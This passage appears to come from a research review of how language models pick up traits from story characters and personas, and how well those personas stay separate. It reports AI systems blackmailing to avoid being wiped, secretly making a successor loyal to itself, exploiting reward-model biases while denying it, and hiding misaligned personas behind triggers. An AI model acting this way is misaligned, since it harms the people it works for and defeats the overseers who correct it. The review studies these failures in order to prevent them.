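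They then asked the finetuned model which of two tasks it would prefer. The table shows how often Kimi chose the first task in each pair. Each training set had 4,000 stories, none of which involved logic puzzles or comfort media, such as a romance novel to suit someone's mood.

| Training stories | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic puzzles over comfort media |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
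| Helper shows no preference | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The model must infer a preference from a character's stiff fingers and then apply it to the assistant's own choices. The effect on logic puzzles suggests that the inferred trait was broader than a preference about spreadsheets, perhaps a taste for analytical work. Stories about Latin and botany had a similar effect. Kimi chose Latin 81% of the time when the helper seemed to like it and 22% when the helper seemed to dislike it.

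The results for GPT-4.1 are harder to interpret. It chose spreadsheets 67% of the time after stories in which the helper liked them, compared with 24% before finetuning. But neutral stories also made it choose spreadsheets much less often, so the 19% rate after the "dislike" stories may have little to do with the characters' preference.

### Rival characters

The researchers put two kinds of character in the same training data to find out which characters the assistant learns from. One is a friendly helper who gives good advice, much like the assistant. The other differs in manner or role. It may be a dismissive helper, a sarcastic one, or a saboteur whose confident instructions make things worse. Or it may be a polite character who is either a peer working through the problem as an equal or the person asking for help.

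When told not to do something, one character starts talking about bees and the other about crows. The researchers call these quirks tracers, because the animal the assistant talks about shows which character it learned from. They also trained models with the animals swapped and averaged the results, in case bees are easier to learn than crows.

Each training set had 4,000 stories about each kind of character, and the trigger appeared in half of them. Kimi produced the friendly helper's tracer more often than the rival's in all five pairs. Against the dismissive helper, the rates were about 50% and 10%. The difference was smallest against the person asking for help, where the rates were about 30% and 20%. The researchers call this difference the affinity effect. They found it again when the trigger was an insult and the tracers were pirate talk and Shakespearean English. It also appeared in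 GPT-4.1 with the three rivals they tried, though GPT-4.1 produced both tracers less often.

The model also learns the rival's tracer, and a change of persona can bring it out. When a system prompt made Kimi sarcastic, it switched to the sarcastic character's animal. A dismissive prompt brought out the dismissive character's animal, and in models trained on the other pair, it brought out the sarcastic character's animal. Prompts for a saboteur or a peer had weaker effects, mostly making the friendly helper's tracer less common.

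In a finer test, the rival was a helpful character with three peculiarities: sarcasm, numbered lists and a closing sentence in French. The researchers wrote system prompts that gave the model one, two or all three. With two, the rival's tracer already appeared more often than the friendly helper's, and with all three the helper's tracer almost disappeared. The order in which they added the peculiarities made no difference. The outcome therefore seems to depend on how closely the model resembles the rival rather than on any single peculiarity.

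### Characters from elite universities

Friendly and dismissive characters differ in many ways, so for a cleaner comparison the researchers wrote stories in which the helper owns a mug, sweatshirt or diploma from an unnamed university. They filled in the name only at the end, giving half the helpers an elite university such as Yale or MIT and the other half one such as Wichita State or Middle Tennessee State. The only other systematic difference between the groups was the tracer, which was whether the helper talked about otters or octopuses when the other person was confused.

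GPT-4.1 produced the elite helpers' tracer in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' tracer in 21.7%. The elite tracer also led in runs with other animals and with less narration, but its lead ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. In Kimi, the rates were 44.7% and 13.0% with one training setup, but did not clearly differ with a higher learning rate (26.5% and 23.3%). The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size depends on details unrelated to universities.

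The same design can shift the assistant's opinions. In another set of stories, one character argues either for protecting future generations first or for helping people alive today first. The researchers made three versions of the same 6,000 stories, changing only the universities. They asked GPT-4.1 open questions about moral priorities and had it choose between pairs of charities. The table shows how often it took the future-focused side.

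| Training stories | Open questions | Choice of charity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters focus on the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters focus on the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

The stories changed the choice of charity a great deal even when the universities were random, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows. Those rows differ by 34 percentage points on the open questions and 27 on the charities.

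Nobody trained the assistant to identify with a university. The researchers suggest that it may resemble these characters incidentally, for example because it is an expert on many technical subjects. Representing the assistant as someone from an elite university may also have helped the model during post-training. A third possibility is that the model defers to prestigious sources, but the researchers cite Slocum and colleagues, who found that the credibility of the people behind a claim had little effect on whether a finetuned model came to believe it. Slocum and colleagues trained models on one claim at a time, with no competing claim, so deference could still explain the opinions, though it is a less natural explanation for talking about otters.

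### A kind of character instead of a name

In all of these experiments, the model associates what it learns with a kind of character rather than a named individual. The assistant and Nikhil are different characters, but they are similar enough that the assistant picks up his behavior. This kind of learning does not meet the fourth condition.

The design of the stories partly explains this outcome. The characters' names changed from story to story, so the trait was consistently linked only to a type of character, "the friendly helper" or "the dismissive one". Training on 4,000 stories about a single liar named Mara would give the model a name to attach the lying to, as Berglund and colleagues did with Pangolin. Whether the assistant would then stay honest is an open question. Given the affinity effect, the answer would probably depend largely on Mara's manner, with a patient, knowledgeable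 trader who lies posing a greater risk than a surly one.

The researchers explain the transfer in terms of the model's latent state, meaning its internal representation of the text so far. Let L_T(x) be the latent state just after the trigger T appears in text x. Across the stories, the model learns that a behaviour B follows this state:

L_T(story) → B

In a chat, it then produces B more often when the two states are more alike:

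P(B | chat) increases with similarity(L_T(story), L_T(chat))

A helper's conduct before the trigger leaves the model in a state much like its state when speaking as the assistant if the helper is friendly, but not if the helper is dismissive. This explanation fits the evidence that emotion vectors taken from stories also change the assistant's behaviour.

No one has directly measured the similarity this explanation relies on. The researchers infer it from how much transfers, so the explanation can fit almost any result. The best evidence for it is the test with sarcasm, lists and French, where they deliberately changed the similarity and the tracers shifted as predicted. A stronger test would compare activations in the stories and in chats before any finetuning, and use the comparison to predict which characters will have the most influence. It could also show whether the behaviour attaches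 to the part of the activation that represents a speaker's identity and manner.

The researchers also think their results complicate Anthropic's persona selection model. Stories about other people are not direct evidence of what the assistant is like, and talking about crows after a prohibition is unlikely to be a distinguishing trait of any character in the pretraining data.

### Simpler explanations

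Learned word patterns, such as "crow" tending to follow "don't", cannot explain three of the results. The stories behind the spreadsheet result contain no statement of preference for the model to copy. The model also gives harmful advice about subjects the stories never mention. Finally, one rival's tracer beats the other's, even though both follow the same trigger equally often.

A subtler objection is that the model learned to mention crows after a run of curt sentences and bees after a run of friendly ones. The assistant's friendly replies would then lead the model to mention bees, even without any representation of a character. To test a related idea, the researchers put the trigger in the user's first message, before the assistant had written anything. The tracers became rarer, but the friendly helper's was still more common. This suggests that both the tone of the conversation so far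 and the model's expectations about the assistant matter.

Another objection is that the stories appeared in the assistant's own messages, so the finetuning may have taught the model that the assistant is someone who talks about bees. This could explain why there is some transfer, but not the affinity effect, because the dismissive character's lines were in the assistant's messages too.

Runs with a base model test the objection more directly. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base on the rival-character stories as plain text, with no user and no assistant. They then used sample dialogues to make it speak either as a helpful AI assistant or as Fred, who is irritable and would rather be watching television. The helpful assistant favoured the friendly helper's tracer in all five pairs. Fred favoured the dismissive and sarcastic characters' tracers, though he still favoured the friendly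 helper's over those of the peer and the person asking for help. Transfer therefore doesn't require the assistant to have written the stories. These runs used harmless quirks, so they don't show that sabotage would spread in the same way. They also don't show how much the chat format adds in a model that already has an assistant.

Some of the finetuned chat models also wrote story prose after the trigger, such as stage directions or narration. The researchers excluded these replies from the rates for the rival characters. Kimi wrote them occasionally and GPT-4.1 almost never, so they can't account for the effect as a whole. They do suggest that a chat sometimes resembled a story enough for the model to continue it as one.

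Dilution is the most serious reason to doubt that ordinary fiction has such effects. In the sabotage experiment, the other 98% of the training data also consisted of stories about helpers in the same format, whereas a real training run mixes stories with code, news and other text. When the researchers mixed their stories with general chat data, simple triggered behaviours persisted. But when they trained the base model on a mixture resembling pretraining data, the rival characters' tracers transferred much more weakly. The experimental stories were also unusually uniform, with thousands of characters reacting to one trigger in the same way. A novel with one treacherous adviser is unlikely to have a measurable effect, but a stereotype repeated across many books would be closer to what the researchers tested.

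One older result suggests that stories about people influence assistants in real training. *Story Imprinting* cites a 2023 study in which Grosse and colleagues estimated how much each pretraining document contributed to a given reply. When an assistant replied that it did not want to be shut down, one of the most influential documents was about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

### Pretraining on text about AIs

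If the assistant learns from characters it resembles, stories about other AI systems might affect it most. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of text about AI by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face a high-stakes choice. The AIs choose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

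Each test question described a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' goals or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The researchers had written synthetic documents about scenarios similar to those in one group of questions, but none for a second group. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. For the last column, the models had gone through the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

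| Pretraining text | Base model, questions with matching documents | Base model, other questions | After post-training, questions with matching documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and they also helped on questions that had no matching documents. They helped more than removing all talk of AI from the training text. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the good examples, the AI considers the bad action and rejects it, whereas the filtered text contains hardly any such choices.

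The third row is puzzling because the model trained on bad examples ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. But when the same kind of documents appeared only in the last tenth of base training or later, the base models chose the bad action 67% to 74% of the time, and the rate was still 42% to 43% after post-training.

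These results show that a model can infer what an AI would do from documents about AIs. They are weaker evidence about the model's character, because the test consists of short two-option questions and the documents were mostly written to resemble the test's scenarios. On a personality questionnaire, the documents about good AIs lowered the base model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but hardly changed broader traits such as agreeableness. These documents also didn't protect models against emergent misalignment.

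Tice and colleagues tried two sets of stories, and both did far worse than targeted documents about high-stakes choices. One set consisted of classic stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The other was about a virtuous being known only by an invented label. Much of a story is plot and scenery, the AI was often not the main character, and the settings were very different from those in the test.

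When the prompt told the model that it was the invented being, the model chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model did. This is only slight evidence that the good traits had attached to the being's name, because the model had also trained on text with most AI discussion removed, which by itself makes the bad action less common.

### Stories written for Claude

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, had more success with fiction. At Anthropic, they tested Claude models on the scenario in which an assistant can blackmail an executive to avoid being wiped, and on similar ones. They suspected that Claude treated such a scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in a story would do. So they trained a base model on stories in which an AI acts in line with the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, and then on ordinary chats. None of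 the stories was specifically about blackmail.

About 14 million tokens of such stories clearly reduced misbehaviour on these tests. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. To measure the effect of one kind of story, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories about characters who handle criticism and difficult conversations calmly. The stories also narrate what the characters think and feel. Adding them reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

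Fiction helped here but not in the smaller models, and the amount of text doesn't explain why. Tice and colleagues used 346 million and 881 million tokens of fiction, many times more than Kutasov and colleagues did. The Claude models are far more capable, which may let them generalise from a patient character to a refusal to blackmail. Narrating a character's reasons may also matter. In a related experiment with chat transcripts, examples in which the assistant merely declined to misbehave cut misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, while examples in which it also explained its values cut it to about 3%. But Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories are necessary, and they say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

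Neither team compared its stories with otherwise identical ones about people, so their results can't show whether it matters that the character is an AI. *Story Imprinting* made that comparison in preliminary runs and found that traits did not transfer significantly more from stories about AIs than from stories about humans. If that holds up, a character's manner and role matter more than whether the character is an AI or a human. A developer could then use stories about admirable people to improve an assistant, and removing stories about evil robots would leave many other bad examples in place.

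Some of the assistant's good conduct still seems to be bound to its name. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues interpret this as the model moving away from the character shaped by safety training and falling back on what it had learned about AIs in general. After training on documents about Claude, models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Like the models that could describe Pangolin better than they could imitate it, these models had learned what Claude is like without fully applying it to themselves.

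## Can one model learn several personas without mixing their traits?

In the story experiments, no trait belonged to a single named character. A developer who wants one model to speak as both a dishonest Mara and an honest assistant can put a marker (her name, a rare word or a description of her) in every example of Mara's conduct, or store Mara's traits in a separate set of weights. If the separation works, the model lies only when the marker is present and is otherwise as honest as before.

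Let P₀ be the probability of some conduct before training and P₁ the probability after it. For a trait T, a marker m and a context c that lacks the marker,

acquisition = P₁(T | m) − P₀(T | m)

leakage into c = P₁(T | c) − P₀(T | c)

Full separation means high acquisition of each persona's traits and no leakage of them into any other context c. Researchers usually use the default assistant as c, but c can also be another persona or a prompt that merely resembles the marker.

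Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, measure this with a single number. They finetuned Qwen3-14B on 150 examples with a hidden trigger word and a French reply, and 350 with an ordinary prompt and an English reply. They then scored how French the model's replies were, from 0 to 1, and subtracted the average without the trigger from the average with it. The difference was 0.00 after 10 training steps, 0.26 after 100 and 0.96 after 160. At 0.96, the average without the trigger can be at most 0.04, so almost no French leaked into replies to ordinary prompts. Middling values are ambiguous, because weak learning and heavy leakage both lower the difference.

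### Names and triggers

The experiment closest to Mara and Tom uses the names Alice and Bob. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, finetuned Qwen2.5-7B to reply in capital letters when the system prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." A third group of examples paired "You are a helpful assistant." with replies in ordinary English.

A second round of training, on replies in capitalised Spanish, tested what the model had tied to each name. If the model already expects capitals from Alice, putting "You are Alice." above these replies accounts for the capitals but not the Spanish. The default assistant should then pick up Spanish but not capitals. Using Bob's name instead should make it pick up capitals but not Spanish.

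Bob's name worked about as well as the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Alice's name pushed the assistant in the predicted direction, but much less strongly. The model's weights therefore linked each name to its own habit, though the difference in strength has no obvious explanation. The test doesn't show how often Alice answered in Spanish, which would be the most direct measure of mixing.

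Triggers have also kept harmful traits separate from the assistant. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) finetuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on 500 malicious replies and 500 benign replies to the same questions. A trigger such as "persona: evil" or "SUDO" came before the question only when the reply was malicious. They did the same for a flattering persona and one that makes things up. Without the trigger, each trait stayed near its level before finetuning. Adding the trigger sharply raised the intended trait, while the other two stayed low. Activations along a direction for evil followed the same pattern. They did not test inputs that merely resemble the trigger.

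### A second persona in an adapter

An adapter can separate two personas more strictly. The common kind, called LoRA, adds a small trainable term to a weight matrix W, so that Wx becomes Wx + BAx. Software can switch the extra term off, which restores the original model exactly. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, used an adapter to give a model an honest persona that reviews what the main persona has just said. It works in four steps:

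1. The main persona answers the user with the adapter off.
2. The software replaces the marker at the end of the answer with a special token and switches the adapter on.
3. A short text tells the honest persona what to look for. In one version, this text is a thought about being free of the constraints of training. In another, it is a message from the user announcing an investigation.
4. The honest persona writes a review and a verdict of pass or fail, and the software removes both before the conversation continues.

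To create training data, Dietz and colleagues gave models tasks under a neutral prompt and under one that invited misconduct, for example by telling the model not to upset a user who wants feedback on an essay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews and saw both prompts, so the reviews contained information that was not in the answer alone.

Researchers tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that another group had trained to exploit invented biases in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. One bias favours answers that mention a country's population in brackets. Llama had also learned to deny exploiting these biases. Half of the test answers exploited a bias.

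| Reviewer | Exploiting answers it flags | Clean answers it passes |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Honest persona, adapter on for the whole text | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Honest persona, adapter on only after the special token | 78.0% | 91.5% |

The ordinary Llama had never learned the invented biases, so its 46.1% indicates how much a reviewer can detect from the text alone. The honest persona must have drawn on something besides the text, and its reviews often named the particular bias. In the third row, the adapter also changes how the model processes the answer under review. In the last row, the honest persona works from the activations the main persona produced, and it does worse. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported results for the best of two to four review instructions.

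Much of the separation comes from switching the adapter on and off. The adapter is off while the main persona answers, so the honest persona's traits cannot leak into those answers, however the training turns out. This is useful for auditing, but it is weak evidence that a single set of weights can keep two personas separate. Traits can still pass in the other direction, because the honest persona uses all of the main model's weights. In many reviews, the honest persona described the exploit correctly but then argued that it was legitimate and passed the answer, which may reflect the main persona's preferences.

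Later methods use adapters to describe a model's hidden behaviour in open-ended English. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains one adapter across many finetuned models whose behaviours are known, so that it can describe the behaviours of new models. Kutsyk and Zieliński train a new adapter for each model they audit. They tested both approaches on eight finetuned models, including one with no hidden behaviour. With five tries per prompt, their adapters named the right behaviour at least once for an average of 66% of prompts, compared with 39% for the shared adapter. They reported a wrong behaviour in 29% of replies, compared with 59% for the shared adapter. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because Split Personality Training judges one answer at a time, while these adapters describe a model's general behaviour.

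### Contexts that resemble the marker

A model's personas can look well separated if researchers test only the default assistant. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. Prompts related to fish or the sea could bring out a persona whose misconduct went well beyond recipes.

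The effect was larger for insecure code. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, misaligned answers to standard questions stayed at or below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. A system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string raised the rates to 25.0% and 43.3%. With the same prompt, the rates were still 22.3% and 31.2% when 20% of the data was insecure code.

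This also qualifies the earlier finding that broad misbehaviour disappears when users in the training data ask for the insecure code. GPT-4.1 trained on such requests behaved well on standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a note, similar to those in the training requests, about preparing material for a class. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same note. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3% of its answers misaligned.

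Whether a model adopts a persona can also depend more on the wording of a prompt than on its meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all required an unusual answer format. After this training, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in that format. The researchers then repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, the model almost never claimed to be Hitler when tested without a system prompt, but it nearly always did when tested with the training prompt.

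Other prompts also brought the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so 90% of the time in some runs and never in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" had a substantial effect. The answer format limited the persona much more reliably, and the researchers saw nothing unusual without it. The story experiments had a milder version of this problem, in which a system prompt could reverse which character's tracer the assistant produced.

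### When nothing marks the persona

In ordinary emergent misalignment, all the harmful examples come from the assistant, and no name or trigger suggests that someone else is speaking. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for what this training changes inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and compared its features before and after finetuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair.

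They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most and steered the model with each. Ten of these controlled misalignment most strongly. The most influential, which they call the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including that of fictional characters.

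Wang and colleagues explain the spread much as the persona selection model does, with these features as the mechanism. Finetuning on bad advice strengthens the features of a harmful character, and nothing in the data confines them to a separate persona. This explanation also fits the shifts in truth scores that accompany emergent misalignment.

Nadaf tested the idea more directly in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Qwen2.5-14B read the same reply twice, once after a prompt that called the speaker reckless and once after a prompt that called the speaker cautious. The words were identical, so the difference in activations reflected who the model took the speaker to be. Differences from four unrelated domains shared a small set of directions. If the columns of U are those directions, removing them from an activation h gives

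h ← h − UUᵀh

Removing the directions throughout finetuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to a model without harmful finetuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. So in this model, the directions existed before the harmful training and were needed for its broad effects. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data, so it didn't produce a model that gives bad advice on one subject and behaves well elsewhere.

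Su and colleagues compared two kinds of harmful data without a marker: openly malicious answers from an evil assistant, and answers that were simply wrong. The malicious answers caused far more misalignment on other subjects but barely changed scores on a general knowledge test, whereas the wrong answers lowered those scores and caused almost no misalignment. Su and colleagues conclude that finetuning shapes the model's character, a latent variable that governs its behavior across tasks. The contrast may be overstated, since Wang and colleagues found that wrong advice alone caused considerable misalignment in GPT-4o. The evidence from activations is also only correlational.

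Further finetuning can reverse much of the damage. Wang and colleagues finetuned a misaligned GPT-4o, previously trained on insecure code, on secure code. After 35 steps, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Finetuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well. But good behaviour on standard questions may again mask a persona that appears only with certain prompts. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful chat, a model tested by Dubiński and colleagues still gave misaligned answers in 0.41% of cases with their coding prompt. That was about ten times the rate without the prompt, although both rates are very low.

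### Do the personas themselves deteriorate?

If finetuning only selects a worse character for the assistant, the model's other personas should stay intact. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep personas distinct and consistent. They had four models play 100 personas, among them a tour guide who knows Himalayan plants. Each persona rated 30 moral statements and questions on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each. They summarised the ratings as

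S = average over questions of SDₚ(μₚ)

R = 1 / (average SD of repeated ratings)

SD is the standard deviation, and μₚ is persona p's average rating on a question. S rises when personas differ more in their answers, and R rises when each persona answers more consistently when asked again.

Training on insecure code made the answers more extreme. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its ratings before training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Across the four models, R fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. The models could still answer general knowledge questions, and GPT-4o made no mistakes in a simple task with the same response format, so they hadn't just lost the ability to follow instructions.

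Most of the loss in consistency therefore comes with finetuning of any kind. The other measure, S, rose by 70% on average, which doesn't suggest that the personas were merging. Their answers became cruder and less stable, but also differed more from each other. Costa and Vicente didn't test whether one persona took on another's particular opinions.

Their best evidence of blurring comes from Qwen3-235B's activations for 1,000 personas. They estimated how many directions the differences between personas span with

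PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. In the final layer, PR was 10.5% lower after insecure code than before training, about 7 percentage points more than the change after secure code. Averaged over all layers, the extra loss was only half a percentage point. Harmful finetuning may make personas less distinct near the output, but this is a small effect in one model.

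### Harmful conduct with an aligned self-description

A model that keeps its personas apart might be able to report which traits it has and when it shows them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that models trained only on examples of a behaviour could sometimes describe it. Tan and colleagues report that models with a trigger also tended to agree that their behaviour depends in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message. But Kutsyk and Zieliński cite later work in which such self-reports became much worse when a trigger hid the behaviour. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) finds that models' ability to describe their own behaviour is domain-specific, and suggests that they may adopt self-aware personas for particular contexts.

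A model's self-reports can also contradict its conduct when there is no trigger. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, finetuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They then showed each model descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one, and asked which it was more like. The table compares these choices with the share of test questions that the model answered harmfully at least once in ten tries.

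| Training data | Harmful answer in ten tries | Chooses the misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports and bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the first row coherent personas and the others inverted personas. The inverted models also fail to identify their harmful answers as their own. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly 97% of the time if its answer was harmless but only 14% of the time if it was very harmful. The split between behavior and self-description wasn't complete, since on other questions these models rated themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model rated itself.

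If finetuning had selected the same malicious character in every case, we would expect the models to describe themselves similarly. A preliminary analysis of activations found nearly perpendicular directions for harmful conduct and self-assessment, which suggests that training can change one without the other. The subject of the data is unlikely to explain which models are inverted, because bad medical advice and bad legal advice gave opposite results. All three coherent datasets come from one earlier project and the inverted ones from two others, so the cause may be how researchers wrote the examples. Whatever the cause, asking a model about its traits doesn't reliably measure leakage.

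### Does clearer marking mean less leakage?

Arranged by what marks the persona, the results seem to favour clear markers.

| Marker | Example | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wang and colleagues' bad advice | Broad misalignment in the default assistant |
| Topic | Dubiński and colleagues' fish recipes | None on standard questions, some on sea-related ones |
| Description in a prompt | Dubiński and colleagues' unexpected character | Little by default, sometimes much under similar prompts |
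| Name | Tan and colleagues' Alice and Bob | Not measured between the two |
| Trigger | Su and colleagues' evil persona | Near zero without the trigger |
| Separate adapter | Dietz and colleagues' honest persona | None into the main persona, by design |

But the rows differ in model, trait, training data and test, so the table can't show that the marker caused the difference. Better evidence comes from experiments that changed the marker and kept the replies the same.

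Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on replies that were half Spanish and half French. When neither half had a prompt naming its language, the model later replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the Spanish half carried the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model replied in French by default. When the French half was marked instead, it replied in Spanish by default.

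They also compared four system prompts, each placed above every example of insecure code. Describing the assistant as malicious and evil prevented most of the broad misalignment, as did stating that its code often contains subtle errors. A prompt worded like the second but with no mention of errors failed, and so did a meaningless trigger. The trigger was at least as distinctive as the descriptions, so a prompt can be easy to recognise and still not prevent the misalignment.

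Tan and colleagues explain this by how surprising each reply is. For a question x with marker m and reply y, the training loss is

loss = −log P(y | x, m)

If the marker already makes insecure code likely, the loss starts lower and there is less pressure to change the assistant in general. A meaningless trigger doesn't have this advantage, but one did work in a different dataset, where 6,000 insecure examples had the trigger and 6,000 secure ones didn't. A model that wrote insecure code without the trigger would have had a high loss on the secure examples. Contrasting examples can therefore make a meaningless marker work, which is probably also why Su and colleagues' triggers worked so well.

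A more specific description in the training prompt may narrow the range of prompts that bring out a persona. When Dubiński and colleagues replaced the "unexpected character" prompt with one about answering personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might, the Hitler persona returned only under very similar prompts. They caution against generalising from two prompts. The source of the training answers also had an effect. In another experiment, they kept the prompt fixed and trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers written either by itself or by another model. After training on its own answers, it showed no misalignment under similar or opposite prompts. Under the exact training prompt, it still gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's answers.

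These comparisons support using a clear marker when it either explains the behaviour or comes with examples of how the model should behave without it. They don't show whether names, triggers or adapters work best, because none of these teams taught the same trait with all three. For Mara and Tom, a fair comparison would use the same lies and the same honest replies under each marker, then test the default assistant, the other persona and prompts that resemble the marker. Story data usually include names but seldom include examples of the assistant staying honest in the same situation. On this evidence, adding those examples may matter more than making the name more distinctive.
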